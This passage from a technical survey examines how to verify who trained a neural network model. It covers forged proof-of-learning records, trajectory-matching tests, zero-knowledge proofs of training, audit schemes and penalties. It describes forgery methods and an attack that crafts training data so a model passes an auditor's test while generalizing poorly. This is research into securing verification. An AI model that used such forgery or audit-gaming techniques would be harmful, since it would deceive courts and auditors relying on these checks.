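A commitment filed before the draw fixes the training data as well as the checkpoints, but it does not show where the data came from. A thief can commit to altered images as easily as to real ones. Whether the verifier can notice the alteration depends on who else has the data. The table compares four situations. In the first three, the verifier replays the record as in the original PoL, using a fixed threshold $\delta$ and checking the largest updates.

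| Training data | What the verifier can check | Forgeries that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether the recorded examples match the published dataset | Tiny learning rates, decoys |
| Secret until the dispute | Whether the replay works, but not whether the examples are genuine | Tiny learning rates, decoys, altered images |
| Committed before the theft | Whether the recorded examples match the commitment | Tiny learning rates, decoys |
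| Never shown to the verifier | Only the checkpoints and the training algorithms | Any plausible series of checkpoints, even with no data behind it |

Tiny learning rates and decoys work with unaltered data, so control over the data matters mainly for forgeries that use invented or altered examples.

If the training data are public, the verifier can check the submitted data against a reference copy. Zhang and colleagues concede that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can detect their altered images with a simple integrity check. But having public data is not evidence of having trained a model, since the thief can download the data too. The verifier may also lack a reference copy for a large language model, because developers filter and mix public text in their own ways.

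### Two hospitals with the same scans

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show that a verifier may well not know the training data. Two hospitals share data so that each can train its own model for online diagnosis. Hospital A trains a good model, and hospital B wants to claim it. Suppose the data are patients' scans, and A submits its genuine record while B submits a forged one with slightly altered scans. The verifier has never seen the originals. B is also allowed to hold the scans, so their presence in its record is not suspicious.

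The verifier could compare the two sets and look for nearly identical scans. Zhang and colleagues expect this to start an arms race, in which the thief has to get past the comparison as well as the replay. B could avoid creating near-matches by altering only scans that A did not use, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two separate halves of CIFAR-10. A court might do better to ask for the original scans. Hospitals tend to archive dated copies, which an expert with access could use as a reference.

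If hospital B had never received the scans, A could use them as evidence. Models tend to overfit the examples they have just seen, so one approach is for a verifier with the data to test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the batches that the record lists just before it. Liu and Sharma object that this overfitting shows that the trainer used the listed examples but does not rule out unlisted ones.

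The ownership test in *Membership is Ownership* also needs the owner to have images that the thief lacks. In its CIFAR-10 example, the owner sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as private evidence. If the whole training set leaked, any 5,000 images from it should have the low reconstruction errors that the test checks for, because the model trained on all of them. *Membership is Ownership* argues that even then a thief would pick the same 5,000 images as the owner with a probability of at most $0.1^{5000}$, but the thief does not need the same images.

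### Fixing the data before the theft

The two hospitals could have published a hash of the shared scans and their labels on the day they exchanged them, so that B could not later pass off altered scans as the shared ones. A forger needs the stolen weights to make the alterations, so a hash published before the model existed could not be of scans altered this way. A hash that B publishes only after taking the model gives no such protection, because B could have altered the scans first.

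In OVIG, the model's owner names the dataset in a public task description before the contractor starts training. OVIG would not suit patients' scans, because Su and colleagues do not keep the data private during a dispute. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer's software hashes every batch as the run uses it and adds the hash to a signed chain. A verifier can later ask whether the run used a particular example. The trainer can keep undeclared data private, but the verifier learns that the run used some.

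A commitment to each batch also helps against an insider who has the true checkpoints and wants to claim that they came from different data. Without the commitment, the verifier has to rely on a threshold tight enough to detect the substituted data. Suliman and colleagues found this feasible against existing substitution methods.

Commitments cannot show that the training data are good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies cryptographic certificates for properties such as accuracy and fairness. The company that supplies the model commits to the model and its training data, then proves to an auditor that the model passes a test, without revealing either. Luck and colleagues attacked such schemes by designing training data such that a model honestly trained on them would pass. They assumed that the company knew the auditor's test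 data, and they left the cryptography and the training procedure unchanged. One model met a requirement of 99% accuracy on the test data but was right on only about 30% of new samples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not detect the attack. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

The dishonest party in those experiments is the real trainer, not a thief. Even so, they show that a trainer can make a valid commitment and train faithfully on data that somebody made up for a purpose. Luck and colleagues' remedy is test data independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means collecting fresh data for each audit.

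### Judging the checkpoints alone

Hospital A may be unable to share its scans with anyone, even a court's expert. The verifier then cannot do an ordinary replay, so the thief no longer has to find data that fit the checkpoints. PoLO avoids this problem by checking watermarks, but it works only for models whose trainers registered before training.

Liu, Li and colleagues propose a scheme that tests the checkpoints for six properties and does not need a watermark. They describe their work as the first empirical study of ownership verification without any of the original dataset. They argue that a thief who had not done the training would find it hard to produce checkpoints with all six properties. One of these is the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which should be smaller in an honest record than in a forged one.

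Chang and colleagues say that, besides the 10% limit on the thief's data, the scheme assumed that the thief did not know the trainer's initial weights and that the trainer saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They relaxed all three assumptions by giving the thief the full dataset and the random seed, which is enough to regenerate the initial weights, and by saving a checkpoint only every five epochs to reflect the cost of storage.

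They then trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and forged a second record for it. The forger starts from the stolen weights and trains back towards the trainer's initial weights, using some wrong labels and a penalty on the distance to those initial weights. The forger then submits the checkpoints in reverse order, so that they run from the initial weights to the stolen ones. The forged record matched the honest one on five of the six properties. It did better on the sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, with 0.019 against 0.021. A verifier who relied on the six properties would have had no reason to prefer the real trainer.

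This is one pair of records for one small network, so we can't infer from it how often the scheme would fail. Chang and colleagues also changed three conditions at once. The wider spacing between checkpoints may explain a good part of the result, because weights can move further in five epochs of honest training than in one, while a forger can place checkpoints anywhere. Still, the thief's new advantages are realistic, since hospital B has all the data and seeds are hard to keep secret.

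### Sorting the forgeries

The replay schemes and the six properties failed against forgeries their designers had not anticipated. Chang and colleagues therefore tried to describe every forgery worth defending against before designing a test. They first set aside records that lack a required part or start from dishonest initial weights, since existing checks can reject those. They sorted the rest by whether the forger works forwards or in reverse, and whether they fake the training algorithm or the data.

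| | Genuine data, manipulated algorithm | Fabricated or missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: choose the algorithm and data, then run them to get the checkpoints | Training with an added pull towards the stolen weights | No example, because Chang and colleagues see no motive for it |
| Reverse: invent the checkpoints, then find an algorithm and data to go with them | Evenly spaced checkpoints with a tiny learning rate | Checkpoints that blend a random start with the stolen weights; training backwards from the stolen weights |

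For the forgeries in the middle column, the two assumptions about computation described earlier imply that a forger who works forwards saves computation only if the algorithm has the stolen weights built in. They also imply that one who works in reverse saves computation only if the algorithm gives nearly the same update whatever the data, as it does with a tiny learning rate.

The right-hand column matters most when the verifier cannot see the data. The thief can then name an ordinary training algorithm, invent the checkpoints and leave out the data, since the verifier will not ask for it. Perhaps no dataset would produce those checkpoints.

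Chang and colleagues dismiss forward forgeries with fabricated data as riskier than using real data and no more useful. This seems hasty. Fang and colleagues had a clear reason to invent data, since they wanted to steer an honest-looking run to the stolen weights, though they failed. Luck and colleagues' experiments also show that well-chosen training data can make a faithful run produce a model with desired properties, although reaching one exact set of weights is much harder.

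### The mutual-information theorem

In honest training, the data shape the checkpoints. In a forgery, something else does, such as the stolen weights. Chang and colleagues express this difference through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $D$ is the training data and $\tau$ a stretch of the trajectory, and the star marks their counterparts in a forged record, their theorem states that

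$$I(D;\tau) > I(D^{*};\tau^{*})$$

for every forgery that manipulates the algorithm and takes less computation than honest training. It relies on both cost assumptions.

The proof adds up the contributions of successive checkpoints. Someone who knows the checkpoint $W_{j-1}$ but not the data is uncertain about both the next update and the hardware noise. Someone who also knows the data is uncertain only about the noise. The difference is the entropy of the update, so

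$$I(D;\tau) = \sum_j H\big(g_j(W_{j-1}, D_{j-1}) \mid W_{j-1}\big)$$

where $g_j$ is the training algorithm for step $j$. With a tiny learning rate, the update is almost zero for any data. It has hardly any entropy, and neither does the sum. When the algorithm has a pull towards the stolen weights, Chang and colleagues argue that the data have less say in where it goes, so the entropy is lower there too.

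The proof has two gaps. One is that the formula assumes the entropy of an update plus noise is the sum of their separate entropies. This is true if one can observe the two separately, but a checkpoint shows only their total. Two fair coins, each counted as 0 or 1, have two bits of entropy, but their total has only 1.5. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the mutual information. The error matters little in the tiny-learning-rate case, where the noise is much larger than the update.

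The other gap is more serious, because the proof never derives its claim that a pull lowers the entropy. In the one-weight model, suppose the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the correct output is equally likely to be 6 or 4. An honest step changes the weight to 1.8 or 1.4. A thief's algorithm that adds a pull of 0.5 changes it to 2.3 or 1.9. In both cases the new weight reveals which example the algorithm used, so the data and the weight share exactly one bit of information. According to the theorem, the thief's record should contain less. Over many steps, a strong pull might well shrink the differences that the data make, so the inequality could hold for long intervals between checkpoints, but this is a plausible assumption about training rather than a proven result.

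### Rebuilding the data from the checkpoints

Measuring the mutual information directly is impractical because each checkpoint contains so many numbers. Chang and colleagues instead compare training to sending a message over a noisy channel. The training data are the message, the training algorithm is the channel, and the checkpoints are what the receiver gets. The more information gets through, the better the receiver can reconstruct the message, so a verifier should be able to reconstruct the training data better from an honest record than from a forged one.

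To do this, they borrow a technique called trajectory matching from research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a few artificial examples that train a model almost as well. The verifier receives the training algorithms and checkpoints from each prover, but no data, and proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the record is complete and tests the starting weights as in PoL.
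2. It creates a set of synthetic images, picks a stretch of the trajectory, and trains a copy of the first checkpoint in the stretch on those images with the prover's algorithm. It measures how far the result is from the last checkpoint in the stretch and adjusts the images to reduce the distance. It repeats this many times with different stretches (300 times in the experiments).
3. It trains several new models from scratch on the finished synthetic images, three in the experiments, and measures their average accuracy on real test data.

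The prover whose synthetic images lead to the highest average accuracy wins.

With one weight, the method amounts to solving an equation. An honest record shows the weight moving from 1 to 1.8 with a learning rate of 0.05. If the input is 2, the correct output must be 6, and a new model trained on that example learns the right weight, 3. A forged record shows the weight moving from 1 to 1.087 with a learning rate of 0.000001. Such a large move at such a low rate would require an output of about 21,752, and a model trained on that example would be useless. If the thief claims the ordinary rate of 0.05 for the same invented move, the output is about 2.4, and the new model learns a weight of about 1.2.

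Altered images would not help the thief here either, because trajectory matching looks for data that actually produce the recorded movement.

The pull towards the stolen weights is a harder case. Suppose the thief's algorithm moves the weight from 1 to 2.3, and the pull accounts for 0.5 of that change. The verifier runs the algorithm, including the pull, as an executable program and finds that the remaining 0.8 again requires an output of 6. The forged record yields the same data as the honest one, so the two provers tie.

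### Results on small image models

Chang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a simple three-layer network, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet34. For each combination of dataset and network, they compared the honest record with seven forged ones, made using the four forgeries in the table above, three of which had both a longer and a shorter version. They divided the accuracy the honest record led to by the accuracy each forged record led to. A ratio above 1 means the verifier picks the real trainer.

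The next table gives the ratio for the most successful forgery in each setting. A dash means no result was reported, sometimes because the synthetic set was too small for the method to converge.

| Dataset and network | 10 synthetic images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three layers | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
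| CIFAR-100, three layers | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The verifier chose the real trainer every time when it used the largest synthetic set for each dataset, with worst-case ratios from 1.07 to 1.41. With smaller sets, it would have chosen a thief in six of the ten settings. In the worst of these, the forged record led to models nearly twice as accurate as the honest record did. Chang and colleagues explain that a larger set has to draw more detailed information out of the trajectory, and an honest trajectory contains more of it. They advise using a large set. But a verifier in a real case would not know how large the set must be, and could find out only by forging records for similar models whose history it knew.

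Some of the winning margins are small. A ratio of 1.07 is the difference between, say, 32% and 30% accuracy, and an average over only three models could vary by that much from one attempt to the next. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 are also inconsistent. The summary gives a worst ratio of 1.30 with 1,000 images, but the breakdown by type of forgery includes a ratio of 1.16, the figure the summary gives for 500 images.

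Training with a pull towards the stolen weights was the hardest forgery to detect in five of the six combinations, as the one-weight example suggests. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to honest training. Forgeries that used no training data were much easier to detect. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, the ratio was 9 for the tiny learning rate and up to 10.8 for the blended checkpoints.

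Chang and colleagues report that the length of a forged record made little difference in almost all cases. But it mattered a great deal for blended checkpoints on CIFAR-100. With ResNet18, the ratio was 6.55 for the longer record and only 1.69 for the shorter one, so a thief could gain by saving fewer checkpoints. They also report that detection generally improves with larger networks and more complex data, which they consider promising for commercial models. This trend is stronger for data than for networks. On CIFAR-10 with 500 images, both ResNets had smaller margins than the three-layer network.

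### What the verdict depends on

All four forgeries predate the test, so the experiments do not include a thief who knows how the verifier will judge the record and tries to beat it. Such a thief could weaken the pull towards the stolen weights, which would make the run longer but more like honest training. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not guarantee a correct verdict in practice, since much depends on how the verifier sets the parameters. They suggest that a court may need a formal proof of the implementation's security. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published attack on their test, and no reply from Liu, Li and colleagues about the failure of the six properties.

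This approach is even further from working for language models. Most trajectory-matching methods are for images, although Chang and colleagues point to one that might work for text. The verifier also has to train copies of the disputed model repeatedly while it adjusts the synthetic data. For a model with billions of weights, this could be far more work than replaying a few intervals.

The verifier needs test data that resemble the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest a public dataset, or examples on which the disputed model is highly confident. A thief may know the public dataset too, and the attacks by Luck and colleagues show how much someone can do with advance knowledge of a test. Collecting the test data after both parties have committed to their records would be safer. In the hospital case, those data would have to come from a third hospital, which may face the same privacy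 rules as the other two. If its patients or scanners differed greatly from hospital A's, A's honest record might score badly.

The privacy benefit is uncertain because the test relies on honest checkpoints revealing something about the training data, and it works better the more they reveal. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together and share gradients instead of data. The attacker adjusts a dummy example until its gradient matches one that another party shared, and so recovers that party's training data. Checkpoints several epochs apart should reveal much less than single gradients, and a distilled image summarises many real ones. But Chang and colleagues did not measure how much their synthetic images reveal, which a hospital would want to know before handing over its checkpoints.

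The verifier also picks the best record among those it receives, without requiring a minimum score. If hospital A has lost its checkpoints or has not heard of the claim, hospital B wins with any forgery that passes the first stage. A minimum score would be hard to set because the accuracy depends on the dataset, the network and the number of synthetic images.

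## Cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and spot checks of committed runs

A zero-knowledge proof of training can show a court that a training record is valid, which a test that only picks the better of two records cannot do. The proof is a short file showing that a stated computation leads to the disputed weights, and a verifier can check it without seeing the data. But producing the file takes far more computation than the training itself, and the proof certifies only what the prover chose to state.

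### What the proof covers

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, set out to prove that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either. For a whole run, the statement is

$$W_T = \text{Train}_{\mathcal{A}}(W_0, D;\, r)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm with its settings, $W_0$ and $W_T$ are the initial and final weights, $D$ is the data and $r$ is the seed. The verifier sees the algorithm and short commitments to the rest. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes commitments of this kind to the initial model, the final model, the data and the rules for using them. In an ownership dispute both parties hold the final weights, so the court's expert can check that the commitment to $W_T$ matches the disputed file.

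The prover turns the run into a long list of equations, one for each small operation, and must convince the verifier that they all hold. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that most systems for large models use a method called sumcheck. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of, say, 4,096 terms. The verifier checks this sum without adding up the terms itself, by going through 12 rounds with the prover, each of which halves the number of terms. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial, and the verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random number.

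A prover who starts with a wrong total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the prover escapes detection in a round only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. If the verifier picks from about $2^{256}$ numbers, the chance of the prover escaping detection over all 12 rounds is at most $24/2^{256}$. Random replays, by contrast, usually miss a single false interval.

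Provers usually replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of their own messages so they can produce the proof alone. A thief can then retry in private, but the odds of success are too small for retrying to help.

### Soundness against a thief who knows the rules

The property that keeps out false proofs is soundness. In the definition that Liang and colleagues use, every efficient prover $P^*$ and every false statement $x$ must satisfy

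$$\Pr\big[\text{the verifier accepts a proof of } x \text{ from } P^*\big] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$.

The definition covers every efficient prover, including a thief who has the stolen weights, the architecture, the data, the seed and the verifier's source code. The thief has no threshold $\delta$ to exploit or selection of intervals to predict, because the proof covers every step and requires each one to be exactly right. In the one-weight model, a learning rate of 0.000001 does not move the weight from 1 to 1.087, so that forgery has no proof. The remaining assumption is that the thief cannot break the cryptography.

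An ownership claim needs slightly more than soundness. A sound proof may show only that some dataset leads from a random start to the disputed weights, which can be true even if the prover doesn't know the dataset. Liang and colleagues therefore use a proof of knowledge, which also shows that the prover has the hidden values. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* guarantees only that suitable values exist, and only up to rounding tolerances. A court would need to know how large those tolerances are and whether they add up over many steps.

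### True statements that help a thief

A thief can get a sound proof by choosing a statement that is easy to prove. The simplest way is to declare the stolen weights as the initial state and do almost no training. Proof systems store numbers with limited precision, so in the one-weight model the thief can start at 2.741 and set the learning rate so low that each update rounds to zero. The thief could then prove a million steps of training that end at exactly 2.741.

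To be useful in an ownership dispute, the statement has to fix four things:

- the algorithm, chosen from an accepted list with permitted settings
- the source of the initial weights, such as a public generator and a seed
- the data, through a commitment that predates the theft
- a minimum amount of work, counted in steps and examples.

A prover who may choose any training algorithm can choose one that pulls the model towards the stolen weights, and the proof will still certify that the algorithm ran correctly. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. This helps a court, because an expert can read the procedure and spot the pull.

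Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep the procedure private but limit the size of the program. A small program cannot contain billions of stolen weights, but a thief could commit to a file of them as the "training data" and declare an update rule that copies them into the model. Every step would follow the declared rule, so a size limit does not replace an accepted list.

Proving that the initial weights came from a public generator is stronger than the statistical test in PoL, which a thief can pass by rearranging random values. The trainer could also derive the seed from its name and a public random number:

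$$W_0 = G\big(H(\text{name},\, \rho)\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $H$ a hash function and $\rho$ the public number. An insider who stole the whole record could not present it under another name, because that name would give different initial weights. The number $\rho$ would also show that the run began after its publication. PoLO's watermarks use the prover's identity in a similar way.

The minimum amount of work matters because a sound proof does not rule out a shortcut from a random start to known weights. A thief who found one could truthfully prove that they had followed it, but they would still have to do the required number of training steps.

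Some thefts still pass these checks. If the seed doesn't include a name, an insider with the full training record can generate a valid proof, and anyone can copy a finished one, so a court still has to rely on dates. The maker of a surrogate model can also give a truthful proof of how they trained it. Zero-knowledge proofs make this kind of theft harder to detect because they hide the training labels, which would show where the data came from.

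### How much the proofs cost

*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. An early abstract, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), gives results for a network of 200 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a later version that takes less than a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, produces a proof of the whole run so far after every step.

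For larger models, researchers have concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* both focus on LoRA. The figures in the table's last three rows come from Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

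| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL*, early version | A training step | 200 million | Under 1 minute | Under 20 kB | – |
| *zkDL*, later version | A training step | 10 million | Under 1 second | – | – |
| Kaizen | All steps so far | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | A LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | – | – |
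| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A LoRA step | – | 17 to 31 seconds | – | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a text | 13 billion | 131 seconds | – | Under 0.5 seconds |

At 22 minutes per step, proving a run of 78,000 steps with Kaizen would take more than three years. Liang and colleagues put Kaizen's time at about 15 minutes per step, which would still mean more than two years. Checking the proof would still take about a tenth of a second, because neither the checking time nor the proof size depends on the number of steps.

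A LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long to prove as to run. Xia and colleagues explain that the proof uses exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which AI chips are not designed for, and has to account for every intermediate value. One LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the system handles one layer at a time.

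The two LoRA systems would not help much in a dispute over a model trained from scratch, because they prove how a developer adapted an existing model but do not show who trained that model. Liang and colleagues' proof does not cover training.

The arithmetic also makes ownership harder to prove. Ordinary training uses floating point, a format that rounds numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that existing proofs verify a whole-number imitation of the training rather than what the chips computed. Small numerical differences grow during a run, so the imitation would normally end in different weights from the disputed ones. A trainer therefore has to use the proof system's arithmetic from the start, or the proof has to tolerate an error at every step, which brings back the threshold.

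### Proofs of selected computations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to avoid both problems. They want governments to be able to check compliance with regulations or international agreements on large training runs. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the architecture, procedure, initial weights and data. During training, it hashes selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor installs on the network separately hashes the messages passing between the trainer's machines.

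The auditor later picks steps and individual numbers within them. The trainer reruns those steps and proves, in the original floating-point arithmetic, that the chosen numbers are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random picks all miss the errors is about $0.99^{4605}$, or $10^{-20}$. Rarer errors are more likely to be missed.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They cite an earlier estimate that proving everything would cost about 500,000 times as much as training. Their own figure is a projection for a system that does not exist yet, and they expect a prototype to take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems. They say the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of gradient computation for a model with at least a million weights, and that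 nobody has demonstrated one. *zkDL* and Kaizen have both done this for 10 million weights, so the claim can be true only of the floating-point proofs they have in mind.

The network device would help in an ownership dispute because it gives evidence from outside the trainer's control that the computation took place, and when. The rest of the design would need changes. Its opening proof takes the committed initial weights as given, so a thief could commit to stolen weights. The training procedure stays private, so a thief could hide that it pulls the model towards the stolen weights. The design also keeps a running total of computation to enforce a maximum, but a court would want evidence of a minimum.

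### OVIG's gradient check

Su and colleagues built OVIG for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor saves the trainable weights every $s$ steps and commits to them before the random draw.

The committee replays each chosen interval as in PoL, then computes the gradient at both the resulting weights and the recorded ones, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients number by number. The interval passes only if each of a series of percentiles of the differences is below a limit. Su and colleagues chose to compare gradients instead of weights because some training rules shrink or cap updates, which can hide a deviation in the weights. They chose percentiles because a single overall distance can hide a large deviation in a few places.

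OVIG's limits are three times the largest differences found when honest training was replayed on ten types of graphics processor. In each test, a simulated contractor altered 200 of 1,000 intervals by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision or changing the data. OVIG rejected every altered interval and no honest one.

In a more demanding test, the attacker knew all the limits. The attacker added a small push to the gradients to change the model's answers on 100 chosen examples, and made the push as strong as the check allowed. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. With OVIG, it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between saved weights. With a PoL-style check of straight-line distance at the same spacing, it changed all 100.

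Honest contractors may fail audits more often than these results suggest. When Su and colleagues reused limits from one dataset on another, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed. At the 1.1% rate, if a committee checks 25 intervals and failures are independent, an honest contractor would fail the audit about 24% of the time.

The main example of the storage and computation required is a fine-tuning run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With $s = 2{,}000$, the run has 500 intervals, and five committee members each replay 25 of them. The contractor stores 46 gibibytes, compared with about 91 tebibytes if it saved every step. Su and colleagues report 14.3% more computation than unverified training. That seems low, since the five members' replays add up to a quarter of the run's steps.

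The order of commitment and audit carries over to ownership disputes, but the gradient check may not. OVIG relies on the company to fix the initial model, the data and the learning rate, whereas in a dispute each prover supplies its own. In the one-weight model, a training example with input 0 and correct output 0 has a gradient of zero whatever the weight is. A thief who used only this example could record any weights, and the two gradients would match. Nobody has tested whether a similar trick works on a deep network, but a court should not use the gradient check unless someone other than the prover has fixed the data.

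### Training Witnesses and the 1-in-100 check

Liu and Sharma designed their system, Training Witnesses, to support scientific claims about what data went into a model. Checking happens on the trainer's own machines during the run, so the verifier does not have to repeat any training. For each update, the system does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch and short summaries of the weights and the optimizer's state.
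2. It lets the trainer's update run, then records summaries of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It uses these records and a secret to decide whether to check the update, with a probability of 1 in 100.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats it with the declared program and compares the summaries, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the result and adds it to a chain of earlier records.

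The summary of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with only $l$ columns, and so records $l$ weighted sums of every row. They proved that any change to a row that leaves all these sums the same must alter at least $l + 1$ of the row's weights. A cheat therefore either changes the sketch or alters more weights, which makes a check of a single weight more likely to find it.

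The trainer's own computer randomly chooses which updates to check, so a dishonest trainer might repeat the training until it selects only honest updates. To prevent this, each run uses a nonce, a number that is valid only once. The verifier registers one attempt per nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure. A registry would also have to limit how many nonces one person can get.

Liu and Sharma argue that with a 1% checking rate, a cheat would need about 100 full training runs to succeed. This does not follow from their own analysis. If a run contains $k$ false updates that the sketch can detect, it passes with probability

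$$P_{\text{pass}} = (1 - 0.01)^k$$

A cheat's chance of escaping detection is about 0.004% with 1,000 false updates, 37% with 100 and 99% with one. A cheat would need 100 attempts on average to escape detection only if the run had about 458 false updates.

The weakness may not matter much against someone who secretly adds training data. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the altered data were spread evenly over the run, and the system almost always detected them in the amounts that earlier research had found harmful. A model thief needs only one false update, the jump from a fresh network to the stolen weights, and the system would miss it 99 times out of 100. PoL's check of the largest updates would catch it, so a version of the system for ownership disputes should also replay any unusually large update.

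The thief may not need a false update. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the initial weights, because they want to support fine-tuning. They assume the verifier has these weights and can inspect them. A court would have to add a test that the initial weights were random, or require a proof of training for the earlier model.

The overhead is low. Training a language model with 2 billion weights on two graphics processors took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Trainers can also post the signed records to a public website during the run. A dated record from each stage would be strong evidence that they trained the model first.

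All of this depends on the obscure program that makes the random choices and signs the records. It runs on the same computer as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering with that shared environment "best-effort". Anyone who extracted the program's secrets could sign a record of a run that never happened.

### Attested hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash together with the results, using a key the manufacturer built in. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can accept that this program produced these results on a genuine chip.

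Xia and colleagues describe this as a fast way for customers to check AI services that run on other people's machines. It avoids the arithmetic problem, since the chip signs for the computation it performed, and it needs no replay or threshold. Training data can stay inside the protected area, which would suit the hospital with patients' scans.

The statement that a trusted chip signs needs to be specified as carefully as the one a cryptographic proof establishes. A thief can rent a genuine chip, load the stolen weights as the starting point and train for one step, and the chip will sign an accurate record of that run. The training program should therefore generate the initial weights itself and include the trainer's identity and the number of steps in its signed output.

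With trusted hardware, the verifier trusts the hardware instead of the person who runs it. Su and colleagues cite research in which AI workloads on protected hardware remained open to attacks through the processor's internal behaviour or the host computer. This matters most when the thief owns the machine and can experiment on it for months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, which is a problem when countries do not trust each other's suppliers. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

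### Deposits and penalties

A check that misses many false records can still deter cheating if failure is expensive. In OVIG, the contractor pays a deposit and loses an amount $L$ of it if any replayed interval fails. Let $R$ be the payment for the job, $p$ the chance of catching a cheat and $\eta$ the chance of rejecting an honest contractor. An honest contractor spends $C_{\text{train}}$ on the work, while a cheat spends $C_{\text{dev}}$ and gains an extra $V$ if the deception succeeds. Comparing their average profits, Su and colleagues find that honesty pays better when

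$$(p - \eta)(R + L) > (C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{dev}}) + (1 - p)V$$

For the million-step run, they calculate a deposit of \$493 if the committee checks 5% of the intervals and \$2,436 if it checks 1%. These figures appear to leave out false rejections. Including the 0.5% rate that Su and colleagues recommend would roughly double the deposit for the 1% audit.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* also uses penalties to keep a contractor honest. In both cases, the contractor can earn the payment by doing the work. A thief has no honest way to win an ownership claim, so the relevant alternative is to make no claim. The penalty must then satisfy

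$$L > \frac{(1-p)V - C_{\text{dev}}}{p}$$

For a model worth \$10 million and a 5% chance of detection, deterring a thief would take a penalty of about \$190 million, ignoring the cost of the forgery. An honest trainer with a 0.5% risk of false rejection would then lose \$950,000 on average by making a claim. With a 99% chance of detection, a penalty of about \$101,000 is enough. A penalty, like a fee for each try, cannot make up for a weak check. Penalties also deter only thieves who can pay and who care about the money, which may not be true of a rival willing to lose a deposit to tie up a competitor in court.

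The following table compares what each method no longer has to assume about the thief with what it asks a court to trust instead.

| Method | Original purpose | Assumption about the thief that it removes | Trust that it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole run | Proving correct training in private | The thief does not know the architecture, data, tolerances or checks | The cryptography and whoever writes the statement |
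| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' selected proofs | Regulation and international agreements | The thief cannot invent records of computations that never ran | The auditor's network device and exactly repeatable training |
| OVIG | Outsourced fine-tuning | The thief does not know the rules or the error limits | Whoever fixes the task and limits, and an honest committee majority |
| Training Witnesses | Claims about training data | The thief does not know the training set-up or the sketch | A program the thief cannot imitate, and a registry that limits attempts |
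| Attested hardware | Checking work on other people's machines | The thief does not control the rest of the computer | The chip's manufacturer and the strength of its protected area |
| Deposits and penalties | Outsourced training | Every forgery takes more computation than training | Whoever holds the deposit, and the thief's concern for money |
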